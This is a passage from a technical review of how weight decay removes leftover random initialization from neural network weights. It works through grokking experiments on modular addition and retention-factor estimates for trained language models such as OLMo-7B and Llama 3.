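### Lowering the learning rate

Annealing, or lowering the learning rate towards the end of training, reduces both the noise each step adds and the equilibrium size √(η/(2λ)). Because this equilibrium shifts with the learning rate, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training as the pursuit of a moving target. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) derives the same balance as a ratio of gradient size to weight size, √(2λ/η), which rises as the learning rate falls.

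The weights can't fully keep up with the falling equilibrium, because the speed of decay, ηλ, falls too. Kosson and colleagues observed this in an image classifier, whose weights dropped out of equilibrium late in training and kept a larger norm than the formula predicts. A weight that receives only noise has a typical size of about 0.026 after 100,000 steps with λ = 0.1 and a learning rate that falls linearly from 0.0003 to zero. That is a third less than the 0.039 at a constant learning rate, but far from the zero that the equilibrium formula gives for the final learning rate.

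Annealing removes more noise in directions where the loss has curvature. Under AdamW, the data and weight decay together pull a weight in such a direction back towards its resting point at a rate of η(λ + h/g). If h/g is much larger than λ, the weight can keep up with the falling learning rate for longer. In a flat direction the rate is only ηλ. The noise that survives annealing therefore tends to lie in directions that have little effect on the outputs, which is also where initialization residue lies.

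### What decay does in language model training

If weight decay removes the traces of initialization this imperfectly, something else must explain why it helps language models. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues looked for that explanation by training a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on web text with decay strengths of 0, 0.1 and 0.3.

The classical account of weight decay explains little here. In that account, decay is a regularizer, which makes the network fit its training data slightly less closely so that it does better on new data. But the model sees most of its text only once, and even without decay, its loss on new text was almost the same as its training loss. Decay also lowered the final training loss, whereas a penalty that only made the network fit less closely would have raised it.

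D'Angelo and colleagues attribute the improvement to the effective learning rate, η/‖w‖. The same step turns a short weight vector further than a long one, so decay speeds up learning by keeping the weights short. To test this, they trained a model without decay but raised its learning rate so that η/‖w‖ matched the runs with decay. Its loss matched theirs throughout training. The higher effective rate also explains why runs with decay look worse halfway through and better at the end. These runs move away from the starting point faster but carry more noise, which annealing then reduces.

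The match held only at full numerical precision. In bfloat16, a lower-precision format that is standard for large models, the runs without decay diverged despite the matched effective learning rate. In a separate comparison at a learning rate of 0.001, all three bfloat16 runs without decay diverged, and decay prevented this.

This is good evidence about a small language model, but D'Angelo and colleagues acknowledge that they did no truly large-scale runs. Their experiments are too narrow to establish their general claim that decay is never useful as an explicit regularizer. That claim also conflicts with the linear theory, in which shrinking the residue directly improves predictions on new examples. Other work does support their emphasis on optimization. Wen and colleagues replaced decay with a rule that keeps the length of each weight matrix fixed. Combined with Muon, an alternative to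 Adam, the rule matched AdamW's loss on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters with 20–30% greater token efficiency.

If the matched run had the same weight direction as the decayed run, as well as the same loss, all its weights would be larger by the same factor. The residue would then make up the same share of each matrix in both runs. This remains a conjecture, because D'Angelo and colleagues compared losses and not individual weights. If it holds, the absence of decay doesn't by itself imply a relatively larger residue.

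### Telling residue from noise

Random-looking weights in a trained model may therefore be initialization residue, noise from the optimizer or a mixture of both, and their size doesn't settle which. Anyone who has saved the initial weights can check for a correlation with them, which residue has and fresh noise lacks. Another option is to train twice from the same initial weights with the examples in a different order. Residue is then the same in both runs, while the noise differs. (Learned weights complicate this comparison, because the runs may share some of what they learn and differ in the rest.)

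Increasing the decay strength can't distinguish leftover initialization from noise, because stronger decay reduces both. It also removes weak signals. If a network becomes easier to interpret after training with stronger decay, that alone doesn't show that leftover initialization was the problem.

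## Grokking experiments: falling weight norm and readable circuits

Grokking is generalization that appears long after a network has fitted its training data. One of the clearest cases of researchers finding an algorithm in a network's weights comes from a grokking experiment with very strong weight decay. The experiment's published settings are enough to check whether decay made those weights readable by removing what was left of the random initialization.

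### Addition modulo 113

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to add two numbers modulo 113. Sums wrap around to 0 at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. An embedding matrix turned each number into a list of 128 values. Four attention heads combined the two lists, a layer of 512 ReLU neurons processed the result, and the network output a score, or logit, for each of the 113 possible answers.

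The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Nanda and colleagues used AdamW with η = 0.001 and λ = 1 for 40,000 epochs. Each epoch was a single step on the whole training set. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%.

The trained network adds by trigonometry. It represents the inputs a and b by the sines and cosines of wa and wb, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and combines these into the sine and cosine of w(a + b). The score of each candidate answer c then comes from the identity

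cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The left side is largest when c is the correct answer. A single frequency separates the answers poorly. With k = 14, an answer off by 8 still has a cosine of 0.998. With k = 35, its cosine is −0.990, so adding the two cosines rules it out. This network used five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

### How readable the weights are

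The best evidence comes from the neuron-to-logit map, the product of the last two weight matrices, which turns the neurons' outputs into scores. The sines and cosines of five frequencies define ten directions. The part of the map outside these directions has less than 0.55% of the map's norm. In a random matrix of the same shape, that part would have about 95% of the norm.

For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's output. Nanda and colleagues also checked that the network depends on this structure. Keeping only the ten directions in the neurons' outputs halved the loss, and removing them made the network do worse than guessing.

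The weights are readable in this sense only after a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves. Besides examining the weights, Nanda and colleagues ran the network on data to confirm what the neurons compute.

Four more runs with other random seeds produced the same algorithm, but each used a different set of three or four frequencies. The result therefore still depends on the random seed, even with strong weight decay.

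### Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

Nanda and colleagues used the known frequencies to follow the algorithm's development before it affected test accuracy. They measured a restricted loss, calculated by keeping only the five key frequencies and a constant in the network's outputs, which is low if the trigonometric algorithm already works. They also measured an excluded loss, which is the training loss after removing the key frequencies from the outputs. This stays low if the network can still answer the training examples by memorization.

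During memorization, up to epoch 1,400, the training loss and the excluded loss fall together, while the restricted loss stays high. The network isn't yet using the frequencies it will end up with.

Circuit formation lasts from epoch 1,400 to 9,400. The excluded loss rises and the restricted loss starts to fall, so the trigonometric algorithm is gradually replacing memorization. The sum of the squared weights falls smoothly, but neither the training loss nor the test loss changes much.

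During cleanup, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the sum of squared weights and the test loss both drop sharply, and the weights become much more concentrated on a few frequencies. Test accuracy therefore jumps after the network has built the algorithm, when the parts that interfere with it disappear. Nanda and colleagues identify those parts as memorizing weights.

### Weaker decay and no decay

Without weight decay or another regularizer, the network didn't grok. Its excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the trigonometric algorithm hadn't formed at all. (Other experiments have produced grokking without decay, as the next section explains.)

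Nanda and colleagues also tried λ = 0.3 and λ = 3. They write that weaker decay slows grokking, but they report that it took about 3,000 epochs at λ = 0.3 and 20,000 at λ = 3. The caption of their plots matches their claim, so the two counts are probably swapped. If so, grokking took between five and ten time constants at all three decay strengths.

Some networks were trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, instead of weight decay. All six with a dropout rate of 0.2 or 0.5 generalized, but their embeddings were much less concentrated on a few frequencies than those of the generalizing networks trained with decay. On a scale where 0 means evenly spread and values near 1 mean highly concentrated, the dropout networks scored 0.19 to 0.26, while the decay networks, which included other network and dataset sizes, scored 0.55 to 0.80. Two of the dropout networks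 had lower test losses than any of these decay networks, so poor performance can't fully explain the difference in concentration.

One would expect this if undecayed initial values made weights harder to read. But dropout also encourages a network to spread a computation over many neurons, and Nanda and colleagues suspect that this redundancy and too little training are the cause. The comparison changes both the leftover initial values and what the network learns, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

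### Why decay favours the general solution

Weight decay shrinks all weights by the same fraction, so it can't favour one solution over another by itself. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) argues that it does so in combination with the loss. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the correct answer's score rises further above the others. So even at perfect training accuracy, the gradient still pushes to enlarge the weights that produce the correct answers, and decay counteracts this.

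Weights that produce large scores with a small norm, which Varma and colleagues call more efficient, do better in this contest. A memorizing solution needs more norm with each added training example, while a general algorithm already covers the new examples. The general solution is therefore more efficient above some critical dataset size. If the network also learns that solution more slowly than it memorizes, grokking occurs.

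Varma and colleagues tested both halves of this argument on modular addition. They found that the weight norm needed for a given score rose with dataset size in networks trained on random labels, which can only be memorized, but not in networks that had learned the trigonometric algorithm.

They also predicted that grokking could run backwards. They took a network that had generalized perfectly and continued training it on a small part of the data. When that part was below a critical size, test accuracy fell to almost zero, regardless of the strength of the weight decay. The memorizing weights in these networks formed after generalization, so they can't be left over from random initialization. The same weight decay can therefore also favour memorizing weights when the dataset is small enough.

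The theory relies on weight decay, so it can't explain grokking that happens without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself may have a similar, weaker effect.

### Sliding along the set of solutions

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) gives a more general theory of what decay does once a network fits its data. It studies gradient descent with very small steps and very weak decay, and proves that training first follows nearly the same path as it would without decay, until it reaches a set of weights that fit the data. After a time of about 1/λ, measured as the accumulated learning rate, decay slowly moves the weights along this set towards a smaller norm.

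*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) illustrates this with a three-weight model whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. Its only training example has all three inputs equal to 1 and a target of 3. Suppose the weights start at (1.5, −0.5, −1), which add up to zero. Training quickly adds 1 to each, giving (2.5, 0.5, 0), which fits the example. Weight decay then shrinks the part of each weight that came from initialization to almost nothing, leaving weights close to (1, 1, 1).

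Here the slow phase only removes initialization residue. The same happens in Boursier and colleagues' linear regression example, where decay leads to the solution with the smallest norm, as in Krogh and Hertz's proof. If that solution also predicts better, the delayed improvement comes entirely from removing residue.

Nonlinear models are more complicated because their set of solutions is curved, and which weights can decay without affecting the fit changes during training. Boursier and colleagues gave a model half the entries of a 20 × 20 matrix built from three underlying patterns and trained it to fill in the rest. The model soon fitted the known entries, but it used more than three patterns. Weight decay later removed all but three, and the model recovered the missing entries. The discarded patterns had helped fit the data, so they weren't purely left over from the random initialization.

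The theorem doesn't cover the addition experiment because it assumes that the weights would settle at finite values without decay. Under cross-entropy, once a network classifies every training example correctly, its loss can keep falling as its weights grow.

### When large initial weights cause the delay

*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) covers classification and gives the initial weights a central role. It builds on *Omnigrok* (2022), in which Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced grokking on MNIST and on film reviews by combining large initial weights with weak weight decay. They argue that the network generalizes once its weight norm has fallen into a favourable range, which takes longer when the initial weights are large.

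Lyu and colleagues object that the norm alone can't explain this. In many ReLU networks, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes the size of the scores but not which answer scores highest, so the same classifier exists at every norm.

Their own explanation concerns how far the weights have to turn. Suppose that training starts from α times some fixed set of weights, with α very large. Large weights amplify small changes, so a tiny change in the direction of the weight vector is enough to fit the training data. For a long time, the weights are then approximately

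α × e^(−λt) × (the fixed starting weights)

where t is again the accumulated learning rate. They are still almost entirely the random start, shrunk by decay. During this period, the network behaves like a linear model that uses random features fixed at initialization. When decay has brought the weights down to an ordinary size, tiny changes no longer suffice and the network has to learn new features. Lyu and colleagues prove that this transition is sharp and happens around

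t = (1/λ) × ln α

For α = 100, that is 4.6 time constants.

In their modular addition experiments with a two-layer ReLU network, larger initial weights or weaker decay delayed the rise in test accuracy, which is the direction the theory predicts. They also constructed a dataset on which a model reaches perfect test accuracy and then loses much of it as training continues, so a smaller norm is not always better.

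### Does cleanup remove initialization residue?

In some cases, then, grokking does depend on shrinking the initial weights. Nanda and colleagues don't calculate how much of the initialization was left in their network at each stage, but their learning rate and decay strength give the answer. With these settings, the time constant is 1,000 steps. Assuming that the learning rate was constant and that decay applied to every weight, the retention factor is:

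| Epoch | Stage of training | Residue left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | end of memorization | 25% |
| 5,400 | middle of circuit formation | 0.45% |
| 9,400 | start of cleanup | 0.008% |
| 10,000 | test accuracy rising | 0.005% |
| 14,000 | end of cleanup | 0.00008% |

Almost all the residue of the random initialization disappears before cleanup begins, while the test loss is still high. The sharp drop in the sum of squared weights during cleanup must therefore come from other weights, which can only have survived until then because the gradient counteracted their decay. Memorizing weights fit this description. Once the trigonometric algorithm gives the correct answers on the training examples, the gradient counteracts their decay less, and they shrink. Cleanup also lasts about as long as this would take, since decay alone reduces a weight to 1% of its starting value over those 4,600 epochs.

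The 0.55% of the neuron-to-logit map that doesn't fit the algorithm can't be residue from the random initialization either. By the last epoch, 40 time constants have passed, so the retention factor is far too small to explain it.

This calculation has two limits. Some of what disappears in cleanup could be Adam's contribution in directions with no gradient, which doesn't follow the retention factor but isn't residue either. Memorizing weights may also get their form from the initialization. A network can memorize by using random features already present, as in Lyu and colleagues' theory, and the gradient then maintains patterns that began as random numbers.

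Lyu and colleagues' formula probably doesn't explain the delay itself. Taken at face value, it would require α to be about 12,000 for the transition to come after 9.4 time constants. It was also derived for a different kind of network and optimizer.

Removing the residue might have been necessary for generalization, but it wasn't sufficient. When Nanda and colleagues trained on only 10% or 20% of the pairs, the network hadn't generalized after 40,000 epochs, though its residue was long gone. The same decay strength also failed for addition modulo 53, where λ = 5 succeeded. Nanda and colleagues suspect that memorizing so few pairs takes little weight norm, so decay has to be stronger to favor the general solution. Varma and colleagues' theory would instead predict the same final result at both strengths, given enough time.

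Test accuracy can rise before the residue has disappeared. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment with initial weights of normal size, η was 0.002 and λ was 0.0001, so the time constant was five million steps. Test accuracy rose after roughly ten million steps, when about 14% of the residue was left.

### Too little decay and too much

Two studies from 2026 examine how grokking depends on decay strength. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, trained 210 small transformers on addition modulo 97, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001. The networks went from memorizing to generalizing at a decay strength of about 0.016. Nearly all of them generalized at strengths between 0.1 and 2, and the time they took fell from 1,090 epochs to 83 over that range. At a strength of 10, training collapsed and all attention heads had identical patterns.

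Verma's boundary applies to a particular setup and length of training. Weak decay acts slowly, so some networks below the boundary might have generalized later. A network without attention needed a decay strength of about 0.05, while a transformer with 85 million weights collapsed at a strength of 1. Some networks lost their ability to generalize when training continued to 20,000 epochs.

These runs also show that networks can generalize with a large amount of residue left. One epoch, or pass through Verma's training data, takes about ten steps, so the networks with λ = 0.1 generalized after roughly one time constant, with about a third of their residue left, and those with λ = 2 generalized with about a fifth left. Verma sometimes seems to use "epoch" for a single step, in which case more than 80% was left at both strengths. Verma didn't test whether the residue made the weights harder to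 read.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, made memorization directly visible by giving 10% of the training pairs random labels. A network can only learn these labels by memorizing them. They trained a two-layer network with 2,000 neurons on addition modulo 113, using Adam with an L2 penalty:

| Penalty strength | Correctly labelled pairs | Randomly labelled pairs | New pairs |
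|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | learned | memorized | failed |
| 0.0001 | learned | memorized | nearly all correct |
| 0.0005 | learned | forgotten | generalized well |
| 0.001 | did not converge | did not converge | did not converge |

At a weight decay strength of 0.0001, the general algorithm and the memorizing weights coexist. Raising the strength to 0.0005 removes memorizing weights, and the network forgets labels it would otherwise have kept. AdamW needed a decay strength about 1,000 times as large for similar results, so these values aren't comparable with Verma's.

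Wang and colleagues also followed individual neurons. Most shrank towards zero, while a few grew and came to respond to a single frequency. Their theory for small weights explains why. Each neuron has two sets of incoming weights, one for each number, and one set of outgoing weights. For a given frequency, each set grows in proportion to the product of the other two. If all three have the same size s and are suitably aligned, the equation reduces to

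ds/dt = Cs² − λs

where C is a constant. The frequency grows only if s starts above λ/C. Decay therefore sets a threshold, and the random initial weights determine which neurons pass it. The neurons that vanish do receive a gradient, so their weights are weakly driven and not residue.

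## Grokking without weight decay or with a rising norm

Some networks grok without weight decay, and their weights often grow as they do. In such a network, nothing shrinks a weight that receives no gradient. If the network's weights are still readable, decay isn't needed for readability, at least in that setting.

### Two-layer networks with squared error

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons to add numbers modulo 23. They trained it on 90% of the 529 possible pairs, with a squared-error loss, plain gradient descent and no weight decay. For a network of this kind, they report perfect training accuracy after about 2,000 epochs and generalization between epochs 3,000 and 4,000. The norm of the weights rose during training.

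Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, had already found the same effect in a network whose hidden neurons square their input instead of using a ReLU. The network learned addition modulo 97 from about half the pairs, again with squared error, plain gradient descent and no regularization. The norms of the weight matrices began to grow at the onset of grokking, but not by much.

So grokking doesn't require a falling norm. Kumar and colleagues also take their result as evidence against Varma and colleagues' theory that training favors the general solution because it needs a smaller norm. Their result is weaker evidence against this theory, because the theory compares two solutions that produce equally large scores, whereas Kumar and colleagues compare an early network with a later one that fits the data better.

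### From random features to learned ones

While the weights w are close to their starting values w₀, a network's output is approximately

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

Training is "lazy" as long as this holds. As in Lyu and colleagues' theory, the network then behaves like a linear model whose fixed random features are the gradients at initialization. Such a model can fit the training data, but it does badly on new examples if the features suit the task poorly. Kumar and colleagues propose that a network groks when it first fits its data this way and only later moves its weights far enough to change the features.

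Kumar and colleagues tested this by multiplying the network's output by a constant α. With a large α, tiny weight changes can fit the data, so training stays lazy for longer. As predicted, a large α lengthened the delay and a small one removed it, both in small networks and in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. In the transformer, raising the decay strength from 1 to 5 also removed the delay, and raising α from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back. They suggest that decay helps a network leave the lazy phase by continuing to change its features. But the transformer left the lazy phase early and still generalized late, so they don't claim that this transition explains every case.

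Without weight decay, only the remaining training loss keeps changing the weights after training accuracy reaches 100%. In the modular addition run, that loss was still about 0.06 when every training answer was correct.

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) show in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* that an L2 penalty can produce such an error by itself. The penalty stops a network trained with squared error from fitting its targets exactly, and the largest relative errors remain in the parts of the target that the current features represent poorly. These errors then strengthen the missing features. The theory predicts a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ), which matched the results from a grid of 84 × 90 trained networks. But models with fixed features can show the same scaling, as Pracher and colleagues point out, so the timing alone doesn't prove that features changed.

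### What replaces decay under cross-entropy

With cross-entropy, networks trained without weight decay often fail to grok. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traces this to rounding errors. As in Varma and colleagues' theory, the scores keep growing after the network has fitted its training data. The softmax function in the loss turns these scores into probabilities by dividing each score's exponential by the sum of all the exponentials. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number below about 10⁻⁷ to 1 gives exactly 1. So when the correct score is roughly 16 ahead of all the others, the computed loss is zero, and so is the gradient that would raise the correct score. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

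A network with two hidden layers, trained on 40% of the pairs modulo 113 with the ordinary softmax and no weight decay, stayed at chance accuracy on the test set. Computing the softmax in 64-bit arithmetic postpones the collapse, but this helped only with larger training sets. StableMax was more effective. It replaces the exponential of a score s with s + 1 if s is positive and 1/(1 − s) if s is negative, so the scores must grow far more before rounding matters. With StableMax, the network grokked without weight decay while its weight norm increased substantially.

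Their other remedy, ⊥Grad, removes the part of the gradient that points along the current weights. Test accuracy then rose almost together with training accuracy, so the delay disappeared. This method is less free of decay than it looks. With plain gradient steps, the update is

W ← W − η(∇L − sW) = (1 + ηs)W − η∇L, where s = (W · ∇L)/‖W‖²

If ordinary gradient descent would lengthen the weights, s is negative and the factor 1 + ηs is below 1. Any component without a gradient then shrinks as it would under decoupled weight decay of strength −s. The weight vector still gets longer overall, because every step is at right angles to it. ⊥Grad can therefore remove initialization residue while the norm rises, whereas StableMax and 64-bit arithmetic leave the residue unchanged.

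The norm can also rise under other penalties that remove residue. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, trained a network on addition modulo 97 with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values. The network generalized while its ordinary norm, based on squares, went up. This penalty pulls every nonzero weight towards zero with the same force, including weights that get no gradient from the loss.

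Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, report a transformer that generalized under Adam without weight decay while its norm rose continuously. The transformer was a "student" that learned addition or subtraction modulo 107 partly by matching the output probabilities of a "teacher", a network that had already grokked the same operation modulo 113. Without the teacher, a transformer trained on 30% of the pairs didn't generalize within 15,000 iterations under Adam without decay, but did under AdamW with λ = 1. The experiment shows that a student can generalize without decay or a falling norm, but not that a transformer would generalize without decay on its own.

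### Why some runs fail without decay

These runs had no weight decay or other explicit penalty:

| Experiment | Network | Loss | Pairs used | Generalized? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | one hidden layer | squared error | 90% | yes |
| Gromov | one hidden layer | squared error | 49% | yes |
| Prieto and colleagues | two hidden layers | cross-entropy | 40% | no |
| Prieto and colleagues | two hidden layers | cross-entropy with StableMax | 40% | yes |
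| Singh and colleagues, no teacher | one-layer transformer | cross-entropy with StableMax | 30% | not in 15,000 iterations |
| Singh and colleagues, with teacher | one-layer transformer | StableMax and the teacher's outputs | 30% | yes |

Nanda and colleagues' transformer also failed to generalize without a regularizer.

The choice of loss is the best-supported explanation for the split. Squared error gives each score a target and penalizes overshooting it, which keeps the scores from growing without limit. But Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more than one hidden layer failed even with squared error, so depth matters too.

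The amount of data probably matters too. With larger training sets, Prieto and colleagues' networks began to generalize under ordinary cross-entropy without decay, until softmax collapse stopped them. Kumar and colleagues trained on 90% of pairs, which is a large share. A smaller share could also be why StableMax was not enough for the transformer without a teacher when it was enough for Prieto and colleagues' network, though the two experiments also differ in architecture.

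Initialization scale seems to affect when a network generalizes more than whether it does. Prieto and colleagues varied α, which has much the same effect as changing the initial scale. They found no value that produced grokking in deeper networks or in networks trained with cross-entropy loss.

The optimizer is a less likely explanation for why some runs succeeded and others failed. The successful runs with squared error used plain gradient descent, and many of the failures used Adam or AdamW. But AdamW made Gromov's networks grok sooner, and Prieto and colleagues also saw softmax collapse with SGD and a learning-rate schedule.

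Some of the failed runs might have generalized with more training. This is unlikely after a complete softmax collapse, because the training examples no longer produce a gradient that raises the score of the correct answer. When Prieto and colleagues switched off that part of the gradient in a network that was starting to generalize, it stopped improving.

### Were the weights clean?

Gromov provides the most detailed look at weights trained without decay, and first constructs a set of weights that solves the task. Neuron k has input weights cos(2πkn/p + φ₁) for the number n and cos(2πkm/p + φ₂) for the number m, and output weight cos(2πkq/p + φ₃) for the answer q, where p is the modulus. The phases are random except that φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃. Networks trained by plain gradient descent came close to this solution. Their weights were periodic, and φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ was strongly concentrated around zero,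 even more so with AdamW.

Gromov also measured how clean the first-layer weights were during an AdamW run. The measure is 1 if a neuron's weights have a single Fourier component and near 0 if they are spread evenly over all of them. It kept rising after test accuracy reached 100%, then levelled off below the value for the constructed solution. Gromov attributes the gap to remaining noise, which decreases with more training and more data. The measurement doesn't show how much noise was left under plain gradient descent.

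Prieto and colleagues plotted the Fourier components of the output weights in a network that had grokked with StableMax and no weight decay. The weights were concentrated on a few frequencies, much like those in Nanda and colleagues' network, but Prieto and colleagues describe these results as "very superficial". Kumar and colleagues don't report inspecting individual weights in their modular addition network, nor do Singh and colleagues in their student, so those two experiments are evidence about generalization but not about readability.

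Kumar and colleagues did follow averages of the weights in a second task, where the correct output is ½(β · x)² and so depends on the input x only through one direction, β. Each hidden neuron had the activation h + (ε/2)h², where h is its summed input and ε a constant. Let M be the average of wwᵀ over the neurons' weight vectors w. At initialization, M is close to the identity matrix, because the vectors point in all directions. Zero test error requires

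αεM = ββᵀ

and hence every weight vector to lie along β, with no random component at right angles to it. In this task, a low test loss therefore implies fairly clean weights. Kumar and colleagues' network reached one without decay, as M aligned with β and the norm rose.

These networks had very little residue to begin with, so they don't show that residue disappears without decay. Gromov's network takes two numbers, each encoded as 97 entries with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The direction that is +1 on the first 97 entries and −1 on the last 97 gets no gradient, because every input gives 1 − 1 = 0 along it. With enough different pairs in the training set, it is the only such direction in the first layer. The other 193 directions all receive some gradient, which can overwrite the random start. Kumar and colleagues' modular network is similar, with one no-gradient direction out of 46. An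 MNIST network is a much harder test, because its many blank pixels create many no-gradient directions.

### Dilution by growth

Growth in the learned weights can also dilute the residue without removing any of it. Suppose a weight vector has a learned part of length 1 and, at right angles to it, residue of length 1. The residue makes up 1/(1 + 1) = 50% of the squared norm. If the learned part grows to length 10 and the residue stays at length 1, the residue's share falls to 1/(100 + 1), or about 1%.

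In the networks that Singh examined, the norms of the first and last layers grew during training. Prieto and colleagues' measurements give a rough limit on the size of any component of the last layer's weights that the updates don't change. After their networks had fitted the training data, the updates to these weights pointed largely along the weights themselves, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9. An unchanged component is orthogonal to the updates, so when the similarity was 0.9, it could make up at most 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the layer's squared norm.

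Dilution probably explains little of what Gromov found. The norms in that network didn't grow much, so the gradient must have overwritten most of the random initial weights, which would otherwise still have made up a large part of the final weights.

Dilution is enough for many ways of reading weights. In the example above, the residue is a tenth as long as the learned part, so a typical weight is off by about a tenth of its learned size, which would hardly change a picture of the neuron. A Fourier transform works with even more residue when the learned part has only a few frequencies, because random values spread over all frequencies. Decay that cut the residue to 0.1 beside a learned part of 1 would give the same proportions. But decay can easily go further, because it cuts the residue by another factor of ten every 2.3 time constants, while dilution requires the learned weights to grow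 another tenfold for the same improvement.

Growth also doesn't reduce the residue's share of a neuron that has no learned part. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, each with residue of length 1, and only ten of them also have a learned part, of length 10. Residue is 100/1,100, or 9%, of the layer's squared norm, yet 90 of the 100 rows contain nothing else. If a program scales each row to the same brightness before plotting it, those 90 rows look as prominent as the others. Without scaling, a reader could ignore them because they are short, but might also ignore a neuron that had learned something useful with small weights. If that neuron's learned part has length 1, residue makes up half of its squared norm, however large other neurons' weights have become.

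## Trained language models: how much of the initialization is left

Researchers can train a small grokking network hundreds of times, but they usually train a large language model only once and don't repeat the run to see how much of the initialization a different decay strength would leave. However, the retention factor depends only on the decay strength and the learning rates, so anyone who knows these settings can calculate it without training the model themselves. Bordt and colleagues calculated it for three models trained with AdamW.

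### Retention factors of real training runs

The smallest of the three models has 124 million parameters. Bordt and colleagues trained it themselves with settings from GPT-3, using 15 times as much text as the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter recommends. Even after this much training, the retention factor for the initial weights is clearly above zero.

The other two are OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, and Meta's Llama 3 405B. In OLMo-7B, the updates from the first 40% of training have decayed to about zero by the end. Bordt and colleagues assume that Llama 3 405B was trained with a decay strength of 0.1, in which case the same is true of the updates from the first 10% of its training.

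These results are about updates, but they also limit how much of the initialization can remain, because the initial weights go through every step of decay. Suppose that "about zero" means 2%. For an update made 40% of the way through OLMo-7B's training, the remaining steps must then satisfy

λ × (sum of η_t over the last 60% of steps) = −ln 0.02 = 3.9

If the learning rate falls linearly to a tenth of its peak, and we ignore the short warmup, it averages 55% of the peak over the whole run and 37% over the last 60% of steps. Those steps therefore contribute 0.6 × 0.37 / 0.55 = 40% of the total exponent. The total exponent is then 3.9 / 0.40 = 9.7, so the retention factor is e^(−9.7), or about 0.006%. A cosine schedule with the same endpoint would give about 0.002%. The same reasoning gives just under 1% for Llama 3 405B.

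| Model | Updates that have decayed to about zero | Retention factor for the initial weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ding's 70-million-parameter model | none | about 90% |
| Bordt and colleagues' 124-million-parameter model | none | clearly above zero |
| Llama 3 405B | first 10% | just under 1% |
| OLMo-7B | first 40% | below 0.01% |

The last two entries are rough, since they depend on what "about zero" means and on the shape of the schedule. But the differences between the models are far larger than this uncertainty.

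Many other models share some of these settings. Bergsma and colleagues list GPT-3, Llama 2 and Pythia, a family of open research models, among those that follow the usual cosine schedule. With that schedule and the typical decay strength of 0.1, the retention factor depends only on the peak learning rate and the number of steps:

| Peak learning rate | 100,000 steps | 300,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
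|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0006 | 3.7% | 0.005% | practically nothing |
| 0.0003 | 19% | 0.7% | practically nothing |
| 0.0001 | 58% | 19% | 0.4% |
| 0.00006 | 72% | 37% | 3.7% |

Larger models usually train at lower learning rates, so a very large model with a short training run could keep most of its residue. But training runs have become much longer. Bordt and colleagues note that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Llama 3 70B reportedly trained on 15 trillion. With the same batch size, decay strength and average learning rate, ten times as many tokens would reduce a retention factor of 50% to 0.1%. In practice developers may change all three, so the number of tokens alone doesn't determine how much residue remains.

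The speed at which a model forgets its training examples doesn't show how much of its initialization is left. Bordt and colleagues inserted questions from four benchmarks into OLMo-7B's training text, four times each, and the model's accuracy on them rose by 17 percentage points on average. After another 25,000 steps, 87% of that gain had disappeared. Weight decay alone is much slower. At common settings, such as a learning rate (η) of 0.0003 and a weight decay coefficient (λ) of 0.1, a weight that received no gradient updates would keep 47% of its value after 25,000 steps.

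This kind of forgetting depends heavily on new text. When Bordt and colleagues continued training their small model on the same 100 million tokens repeatedly, its advantage on the inserted questions stopped shrinking before it reached zero. The retention factor would have been the same with new text, so a model that forgets examples quickly can still keep much of its residue.

### Parameters that escape decay

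A retention factor calculated from λ applies only to parameters subject to weight decay. Developers often exempt biases, which are constants added to a neuron's input, and the gains of normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing through a network. Exempting them leaves no trace of random initialization, because biases usually start at 0 and gains at 1.

The embedding matrix has one row of weights for each token in the model's vocabulary, and these rows start at random values. In the models that *Transformers Are Born Biased* examines, these values have a standard deviation of 0.02, as in most of the other matrices.

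In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) found that some developers exempt embeddings from weight decay, some apply it only to the rows of tokens in the current batch, and some apply it to every row at every step. The first version of OLMo didn't decay its embeddings, while version 1.7 did. If Bordt and colleagues analysed the first version, the factor of 0.006% doesn't apply to its embedding matrix, and any row that training never used still has its full starting value.

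### Tokens that never occur in training

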